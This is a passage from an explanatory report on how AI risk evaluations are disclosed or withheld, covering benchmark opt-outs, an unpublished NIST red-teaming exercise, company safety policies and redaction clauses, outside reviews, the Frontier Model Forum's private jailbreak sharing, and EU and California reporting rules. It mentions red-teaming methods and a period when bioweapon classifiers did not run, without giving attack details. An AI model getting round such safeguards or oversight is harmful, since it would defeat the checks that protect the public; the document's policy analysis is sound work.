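The developer of a model in a public benchmark may be able to keep a result from being published without giving any assessors access. Under the AILuminate policy, MLCommons notifies providers before it publishes results for their systems, and providers can opt out. MLCommons publicly lists the systems whose providers have opted out.

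Opting out can make the published results misleading as a whole. Suppose a benchmark covers ten systems and four of them would be graded "Poor". If the providers of those four opted out, the published table would contain six systems and no "Poor" grades. The six grades would be correct, but readers would think the industry was doing much better than it was.

The public list limits the damage. In the example, a reader who knew that four systems were missing could work out that up to 40% of the ten might deserve a "Poor" grade. The list doesn't explain why a system is missing, but a buyer could ask the provider why it opted out. The reason could be innocent, such as a plan to replace the system soon or a disagreement about the marking.

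The right to opt out is narrower for open-weight models. This makes sense because outsiders can test such a model without the developer's cooperation.

Notifying the provider is useful even if the provider has no right to opt out. It may find that the testers used the wrong version of its model or a faulty setting, and can point this out before the error spreads. A benchmark could keep the notice, print the provider's objections beside the grade, and accept an opt-out only if the provider showed that the result was wrong or hazardous. Some companies would probably respond by refusing testers access to models that run on the companies' own servers.

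### The US government study that nobody published

Governments can also keep results from the public. In August 2025, WIRED reported on an October 2024 test of AI systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, had helped to run. Several dozen researchers spent two days at a computer-security conference in Arlington, Virginia, red-teaming the systems, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. The systems included Meta's Llama and a product that generates video avatars. The researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data.

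NIST had a report on the exercise ready near the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it. People familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously, told WIRED that it was one of several NIST AI documents left unpublished for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. That reason has not been proven.

NIST might have had grounds to withhold some of the report. A list of 139 working ways to misuse AI products could help attackers, particularly if the companies had not yet fixed the flaws. The companies had taken part in the exercise and could learn about the flaws directly. The teams also tried out NIST's own framework for managing AI risks and found some of its categories too loosely defined to be useful. Publishing that finding would not have helped attackers, and other organisations that use the framework could have learned from it. NIST could have published it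 along with the number of flaws, and withheld the methods.

None of the arrangements that protect evaluators from companies would have helped, because here the government held the report. Charnock and colleagues, for example, treat a government body as the last resort when a developer ignores a serious problem. The researchers in Arlington would have needed their own right to publish, perhaps after a fixed period in which NIST could ask for redactions.

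### Telling politics from hazard

An outsider who learns only that a report is missing can't tell why. Some facts about the decision would help, and a tester could reveal them without giving away the hazardous material:

| Fact about the restriction | Typical of a hazard | Suggests another reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Attack methods, questions or answers | The whole document, including its limitations and general lessons |
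| Who received the full version | People who can fix the problem or check the work | Nobody outside the organisation |
| What would end the restriction | A fix, a date or a new safeguard | A change of leadership, a product launch, or nothing that anyone has named |
| When the tester wrote the rule | Before it knew the result | After it saw the result |

No single row is conclusive. A tester may discover a hazard it hadn't anticipated and need a new rule, and a timid official may withhold a whole document because checking it line by line takes too long. But withholding a report would be hard to defend as a safety measure if the case fell in the right-hand column on every row. On WIRED's account, the NIST report fits that column on at least the first row.

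The public can't ask any of these questions until it knows that a restriction exists, and a public log like the one Navaie proposes would make restrictions public. WIRED's article appeared more than six months after the Biden administration ended. With such a log, a journalist could have asked about the missing report within weeks.

Someone who wanted to suppress a report could keep it out of the log. The tester can make this harder by registering each evaluation before it starts, with an expected publication date, as researchers do with medical trials. An overdue report would then be visible even if nobody explained the delay. Early registration also draws less attention to withheld results, because a withheld biology result, for example, would first appear as a routine entry in a log of every test. If the log contained only dangerous results, each new entry would attract people looking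 for something to exploit.

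## How companies, industry bodies and standards organisations set the norms

Early registration and public logs are still proposals. The norms that testers follow today mostly began in one company's policy. Other companies copied parts of it, industry bodies turned some into guidance, and standards organisations are now writing a few into formal documents. A norm's value to readers depends largely on who can enforce it at each stage.

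### One company's policy and its imitators

In 2023 METR proposed that AI companies publish frontier safety policies, in which they commit in advance to testing for certain dangerous abilities and explain what they will do if they find them. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

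At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frontier AI safety policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and nine gave conditions for halting a release. Seven said they would test in a way that does not underestimate the model's abilities. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation among the threats they cover.

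Anthropic's original policy has changed a great deal since others copied it, with nine versions issued by July 2026, five of them that year. The largest rewrite, in February 2026, separated the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if others don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

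The Anthropic employee who led this change defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They acknowledge that readers could easily have understood the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Other companies wrote their own policies while the old one was in force.

### What five companies promise

The table compares five companies' policies. Anthropic's entry describes the version of 8 July 2026, and OpenAI's describes the version of April 2025, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026. The other three entries describe the policies in force at the end of 2025, though Google DeepMind has since issued a newer one.

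| | What it promises to publish | What it may leave out | How rivals affect its duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months, with test results | Material it redacts for legal, commercial, safety, privacy or other reasons, if it discloses each redaction | It may justify going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from other companies' models |
| OpenAI | Reports on abilities and safeguards with each major launch | Details that would harm safety or reveal intellectual property | It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
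| Google DeepMind | It aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that it has not mitigated | Proprietary and sensitive information | Whether it follows its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | It plans to keep sharing model cards and research papers | Whatever it doesn't consider relevant | Its thresholds count only harm that its model would "uniquely enable" |
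| xAI | It may publish benchmark results and reviews of its compliance | Details that affect public safety, national security or intellectual property | It has few fixed duties to relax, since it lists procedures that it "may utilize" |

Anthropic makes the most specific promise about timing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each risk report to cover every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

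The policy is less specific about the tests. It requires Anthropic to report its evaluations and their results but has no equivalent of STREAM's 28 criteria, so a report could comply without stating how many questions a test contained or how long the human experts had to answer them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that in April 2025 OpenAI added safeguards reports to its existing capabilities reports and planned to release both with each new model. Readers can easily tell on launch day whether a report is missing. But this schedule may leave out models that OpenAI uses only internally, which Anthropic's rules can cover.

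Google has often published more than its framework promised. The framework's 2025 commitment concerned telling governments about serious risks, but Google also published a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that included the model's manipulation results. Google could stop publishing such reports without breaking that commitment.

### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry as a whole to be high, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must add four things to its report:

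- a comparison of its models and protections with those of its competitors
- an explanation of how this comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of continuing
- the steps it took to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. Readers should therefore learn how large the risk is as well as how it compares.

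Rivals' conduct can also increase Anthropic's duties. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all relevant competitors can show strong protections, Anthropic must match or exceed those protections, and delay until it does. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

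OpenAI's clause covers the opposite case, in which a rival behaves badly. Before relaxing its own requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival had changed the level of risk in the world, and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase it further. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) interpreted the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one, but that summary leaves out these conditions.

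Meta builds the comparison into its definition of a threshold. Suppose a rival's downloadable model already helps people with a certain step in making a weapon. On a literal reading, a new Meta model that gives the same help would not "uniquely enable" the harm, so Meta might never count it as crossing the threshold. Meta may then have no adjustment to announce, whereas under OpenAI's clause the public should hear about one.

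None of these clauses sets conditions for the comparison. Anthropic requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors in some cases, but it doesn't require the models to be compared with matching safeguards, elicitation effort or graders. It acknowledges that it will often have too little information and have to use its best judgement. A company could therefore cite a merely "descriptive" comparison, like the one between Model B and its rival, as evidence that its model adds little risk.

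### Anthropic's redaction clause in use

Anthropic lists four grounds for redacting a risk report: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The grounds "include but are not limited to" these four, so Anthropic can redact for other reasons too. A requirement added in July 2026 is more useful, because it makes Anthropic disclose the existence of each redaction in the public report. Anthropic also aims to give a brief reason for each one, but warns that this will often be "very high-level".

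Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the full report, including material withheld from the public, and gives all staff with regular clearance a minimally redacted version. When it conducts a full external review, at least one reviewer sees each section with no redactions except those needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable.

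From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own progress. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR wrote. The project was separate from the embedded arrangement that Anthropic announced in October.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

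METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, compared the public report with the private one. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

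Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that sharing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". A method that speeds up AI research is a valuable trade secret, and a company that believes the field is moving too fast also has a safety reason to keep it from competitors, so an outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed.

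Readers were still better off than with the company's report alone, because they learned that important evidence was missing, what kind of evidence it was, and that a reviewer who had seen it disagreed with part of the public account. In February, METR had also criticised the previous risk report, which it did not think adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

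Anthropic's policy requires a full review of this kind if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". The company must also arrange a review, which may be private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. A model is highly capable if Anthropic decides that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the company's executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide that a reasonable outside researcher would find the redactions important.

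The model condition is already difficult to interpret. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the rule on redacted reports applies to models, and it's unclear whether a report covering only current models would trigger it.

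### The study that graded twelve policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the same twelve companies that METR had compared. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so an outsider who disagrees with a score can see how it was reached.

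Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had written down for each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
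| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could improve most quickly on governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. Other industries already have these arrangements, so companies could adopt them without new science. Analysing risks is harder, and even the best practices combined reached only 28%.

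METR found an accountability section in all twelve policies, but Stelling and colleagues gave the typical company a fifth of the available marks for governance. The results are compatible because METR counted whether a policy dealt with a subject at all, and a policy can do that by promising to explore outside oversight without naming an overseer.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. They also warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If one company relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, a third can cite both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's would slow this but wouldn't stop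 it.

The study graded documents, so a company that broke a good written promise would keep its marks, while one with a good unwritten practice would get none. The scores show whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and they involve judgement. The grading criteria also came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable level of risk from decades of accident records, which AI companies don't have.

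Anthropic's 34% is also out of date, because the study appeared two months before the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. The rewrite removed the unilateral commitment to pause but added regular risk reports and a route to outside review, so the new version might score higher on governance and lower on treating risks.

### The Frontier Model Forum's briefs and private exchange

The Frontier Model Forum publishes briefs on practices that its members can agree on. One sets out reporting tiers for biological tests, and another, from May 2026, covers sharing information about risks. The briefs are not binding, even on members, but a safety team can cite them when it argues for publishing a sample question or withholding a threat model.

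In March 2025 the Forum's members went further and signed an agreement to share information privately. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the companies in the pilot as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Shared information must fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities.** Weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting its training data.
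- **Threats.** Attempts to break into or tamper with models, including who may be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern.** Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

A manipulation result could only fit the last category, and the Forum's examples don't include it.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The brief lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. A company may use a rival's jailbreak to test its own model, but not to compete with that rival in other ways. The Forum designed the exchange to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Companies might otherwise fear that discussing their products with rivals could look like collusion.

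Private sharing suits information that is useful to defenders but dangerous to publish. If testers at one company find a wording that defeats their model's safeguards, other companies can check whether it also works on theirs. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had improved their models as a result. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance on prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses.

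The Forum's own account is the only public evidence of these improvements. It hasn't said how many items members shared, which companies contributed or what anyone fixed. Some of this information is sensitive, but a yearly count of items in each category would help readers judge whether members share a lot or almost nothing, and would reveal very little to an attacker.

The pilot has six companies and is also much narrower than the trusted network in the Forum's reporting tiers. xAI and the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models are not in it. The Forum plans to add other frontier companies first and is exploring how to share with governments.

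The Forum warns governments against rules that would make companies share less. If telling another company about a near miss could automatically trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, lawyers would advise staff to stay quiet. This concern is fair, because members have no obligation to share anything. But if regulators can't see the exchange, six competitors could know about a serious weakness before any public authority does. Requiring companies to report severe incidents separately would solve much of this problem without changing the informal exchange.

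### Terms of use and formal standards

An organisation can quickly enforce a practice by writing it into its terms of use. MLCommons owns the AILuminate name, so it can set conditions for quoting a grade without a law or an agreement among rival developers. But a developer that dislikes the terms can use its own test instead.

Formal standards apply more widely but take longer to develop. The US standards agency NIST, which has no power to regulate AI companies, has drafted NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. Anyone may follow it, and governments and other testers can borrow from it.

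The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cites the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 throughout its July 2026 guidance. It takes three design principles from the draft, which are that testers should make comparisons meaningful, keep the test close to real use and control its cost. The network also advises outside evaluators, particularly on elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation. For example, it recommends that testers who refine their prompts record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

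The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and has since changed its name and refocused on the science of measurement. This makes agreement easier, because governments that disagree about how to regulate AI can still agree on how to count correct answers. It also limits the guidance, which mainly covers setting objectives, choosing tests and running them. The guidance excludes interpreting results and testing AI agents, so it offers little help to a company deciding whether to publish a dangerous result.

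The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are developing ISO/IEC 42119-8, the part of their AI testing series that covers generative systems that take text prompts and produce text. Committees of national experts write such documents in stages, and national standards bodies comment and vote on the drafts. Countries without a leading AI company therefore have a say that they don't have in the Frontier Model Forum. The process takes years, while developers release new models every few months.

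MLCommons has contributed material on responsible disclosure to ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard that is still in development and may change before publication. MLCommons had already dealt with disclosure in its own jailbreak benchmark, where it judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow. If national bodies accept a similar rule, testers who have never used the benchmark could adopt a practice that MLCommons devised for eight models.

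A finished ISO standard would be voluntary on its own, but it would gain force if a customer required it in a contract, an auditor certified companies against it, or a law referred to it. A hospital buying a chatbot could then ask for test results that meet the standard, without writing its own rules on sample size or disclosure.

### The conference checklist

Academics who test AI models usually have no safety policy, but they need to publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper. In the 2025 version, authors must state whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. The examples listed include pretrained language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet.

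Authors answer each question on the NeurIPS checklist with yes, no or not applicable, and give a short justification. NeurIPS suggests safeguards such as usage rules, restricted access and safety filters, but acknowledges that effective ones are difficult to provide and asks only for a good-faith effort. It rejects papers that omit the checklist, but doesn't automatically reject those whose authors answer "no" to a question and explain why.

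The question makes authors consider misuse before they submit, and lets reviewers challenge a weak answer. It doesn't require anyone to check that the safeguards work or stay in place after the conference. By then the authors may have put the paper online, where the conference has no control over it.

The checklist question also covers only part of what can be dangerous. It concerns data and models, but a misuse evaluation's findings or elicitation techniques may also be hazardous. A university team that describes a new way to bypass safeguards but releases no model or dataset could reasonably answer "not applicable", although another question on the checklist covers negative social impact more generally.

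Other questions on the same checklist encourage openness by asking whether the paper discloses enough to reproduce its main results, provides the data and code, and reports error bars. These questions are close to STREAM's requirements, and a team that withholds hazardous prompts has to explain why when answering the ones on reproducibility. The checklist accepts such explanations but has no option for an attestation by someone who has seen the prompts. Adding one would let a reviewer tell whether a team was being careful or merely secretive.

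### Which norms are binding

Few of these norms oblige anyone to publish a result.

| Norm | Who has to follow it | What happens if they don't | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policy | The company, by its own choice unless a law applies | Criticism from staff, reviewers and the public, and possible legal action where a law applies | METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports |
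| STREAM and the Forum's reporting tiers | Nobody | Nothing | STREAM's own developers have graded three reports with it |
| Forum's sharing agreement | The companies that signed it | The terms limit how they use shared information, but sharing is voluntary | The Forum reports a successful first year |
| AILuminate terms | Anyone who quotes an official result | MLCommons can object to misuse of its name | MLCommons publishes grades under them |
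| NIST AI 800-2 and the network's guidance | Nobody | Nothing | NIST's document was still a draft when the network built on it |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Nobody | Nothing, unless a later contract or law refers to it | In development |
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors who submit a paper | Rejection if the checklist is missing | Part of every submission |

The AILuminate terms and the NeurIPS checklist have clear penalties because the organisations behind them control something people want, either a grade or a publication. Neither organisation can make a developer disclose a dangerous result it would rather keep private.

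Some company policies are starting to gain legal force. California can fine large developers that break their own published frameworks, which gives companies a reason to be careful about what they put in them. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its *Preparedness Framework* and designed to meet the baseline requirements of laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices the law does not require. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents.

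Keeping a voluntary policy separate from a compliance framework can be sensible, since the policy may use broader definitions than a statute. But a company can also put its modest promises in the document that regulators enforce and its ambitious ones in the document that it can rewrite. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays this criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who accuses Anthropic of being the first company to create a weaker compliance framework, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticisms with a list of costly decisions in favour of safety, including delaying Mythos and filtering biological content aggressively.

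### Whether companies write rules that suit them

Anthropic's record contains some evidence for this charge. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy during the first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The new policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic said the short interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but few regulated industries let a company set itself a longer deadline after missing one.

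OpenAI's timing invites similar suspicion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework after determining that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyber abilities. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Such an incident is a good reason to strengthen the rules, but it also comes when the existing rules would be most burdensome for the company.

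Changes to a policy aren't always self-serving. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in the scale of a model. Anthropic replaced the number with a more general requirement after finding that its testing methods couldn't give confident predictions about such a buffer. An outside standard could easily have required a measurement that nobody could make, as Anthropic's first policy did.

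The revisions to the threshold for automated AI research are harder to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that AI must double the rate of progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier, would not be enough. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Both changes could have let the company delay stricter rules, but in November it announced that it had met the threshold.

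Companies can also argue that only they have the evidence, including unreleased models, training records and user logs, so outsiders might write rules that are impossible to follow or that miss the real danger. Some failures come to light only because a company reports them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from Anthropic's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. Outside testers using the public version of Claude would have had little chance of discovering this.

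Companies hold the models and the data, which is a good reason to make them gather and report the evidence, but not to let them decide how much evidence is enough or which parts to withhold from the public. METR held neither Anthropic's models nor its data, but once it had access, it could judge that the public report understated the company's progress.

Anthropic accepts much of this. Its policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic chooses its own reviewers in consultation with its board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It excludes organisations with a financial stake in the company and prefers reviewers whose income doesn't depend entirely on AI developers.

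STREAM already shows how outsiders and companies could divide the work. Companies would still supply all the evidence, but they would no longer choose which questions to answer. No developer is required to use STREAM.

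## What laws and government agreements require to be published

The European Union, California and New York have each written reporting rules for the most powerful models, although New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government also tests new models before release, but the arrangement doesn't require anyone to publish anything.

### The European Union's two versions of a report

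The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Roughly, these are the most capable models, which could do widespread harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how companies can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the Act. According to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, the Code's Safety and Security chapter matters only to a small number of providers.

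A company that signs this chapter prepares a full model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and in some cases a summary for the public. The AI Office must have the full report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model.

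The full report covers much of what STREAM asks for, including:

- all test results that help to explain the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the testers ran and scored each test and drew out the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines where these apply, and across versions of the model
- the risk with safeguards in place, compared with the risk when testers fully draw out the model's abilities
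- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety argument would no longer hold.

The random samples go further than STREAM, which calls for only a typical question. They prevent a company from choosing five flattering transcripts, and the AI Office can ask for more.

The public is entitled to much less. Companies must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary has to describe the results and safeguards only at a high level, so a company could probably comply without publishing any scores. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and material that would weaken its safeguards. The Code doesn't require it to mark or explain these removals, so a reader can't tell whether a missing score was removed for safety,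 removed for commercial reasons or never in the report.

The Code gives some outside testers stronger publication rights than voluntary arrangements usually do. Companies must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure and meet a few other conditions, the company can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless, for example, publishing them would materially increase the risk. OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors have no such time limit.

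### Manipulation as a listed risk

Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The methods include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly over several exchanges and where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

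For less established risks, a company may choose any criteria it finds suitable for deciding that a risk is acceptable. For manipulation and the other three listed risks, it must define measurable levels, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and describe and justify them in its safety framework. The AI Office receives the framework unredacted, so it can check how close a model came to the next level. Readers of Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro couldn't do this because Google didn't disclose its alert thresholds. The Code wouldn't necessarily help them, since it requires companies to publish only a summary of the framework.

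### A comparison that removes the duty to publish

If a company shows that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, it has fewer duties. It doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators before release, give independent evaluators free access afterwards, update the full report every six months or publish a summary. It still has to report to the AI Office and justify its use of the label. This is a comparison gate with legal consequences, and the new model must meet three conditions:

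- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin of error. Minor gains don't count if they add no material risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The earlier model must also qualify as a safe reference. It must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, and the company must have no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The company must also know the model in detail. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, but for a rival's model the company would need everything necessary for a full assessment, including the weights (the numbers that training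 adjusts). A company therefore usually can't use a competitor's closed model to justify its own, though some companies' safety policies would allow this.

The benchmark condition can be hard to meet with a small set of questions. Suppose the invented company's Model A and a later Model C both score 40% on the 120 troubleshooting questions. If the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 12 points either way, so Model C could be considerably better than Model A. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 2,050 independent questions. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors but gives no numbers, so companies and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about what counts as negligible.

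Light-weight benchmarks also suit some risks better than others. Written questions can give a rough idea of a model's knowledge of biology, but measuring manipulation properly takes trials with people. Zaman and colleagues found that a model's ranking on one automated task may not hold on another. A company that wanted to use the label for manipulation would need to run several tests, and the Code requires the new model to score no higher on any relevant test.

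The definition also doesn't seem to stop a company from using Model C as the reference for Model D, and Model D for Model E. If each model were slightly more capable than the last, no single step might look material, even though Model E could be much more capable than Model A. Requiring a comparison with the last model that outside evaluators had tested would prevent this.

The rule saves work when a company releases a minor update, but it also makes a missing summary ambiguous. The model may be no riskier than its predecessor, the company may have decided that a summary wasn't necessary, or it may have broken its commitment. Publishing one sentence that names the reference model would distinguish these cases without revealing anything dangerous.

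The Code is also unclear about how the exemption works when a company assesses several risks. It defines "similarly safe or safer" separately for each risk. A company can skip the six-monthly updates only if its model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, but the rule on public summaries doesn't state this condition. A company might argue that being as safe as an older model on biological risk excused it from publishing anything, even if the new model was much more manipulative. The AI Office could reject that argument, which would defeat the purpose of the rule, but the text would be clearer if it repeated the condition.

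### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A very capable model trained with less computation could therefore fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definition of covered models.

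Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report by the time it makes the model available to others. Smaller developers need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took to follow their own safety framework. They can include all this in an ordinary model report.

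Because SB 53 requires summaries, a developer can comply without stating how many questions a test had, what prompts it used or how human experts scored. The invented company's sentence about Model B Mini, "The model performed below expert level", might count as a summary of a result. The law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice but doesn't require it.

A developer may redact material only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it in the published document, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

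Suppose the invented company removes the prompts that raised Model B's score to 61%. Under SB 53 it might write, "We removed two paragraphs describing our prompts because they could help someone bypass the model's safeguards." This explanation resembles the public entry in Navaie's proposed log but lacks the review date and signatures. It lets a reader distinguish a safety reason from a commercial one, if the company describes its reason honestly.

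The company keeps the unredacted version, presumably so that the state can seek it in a dispute, and no outsider automatically sees it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests and limits access to staff who need them.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

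The penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as large. The penalty matters less to the biggest companies, which might worry more about the publicity.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments aligned the act with California's law.

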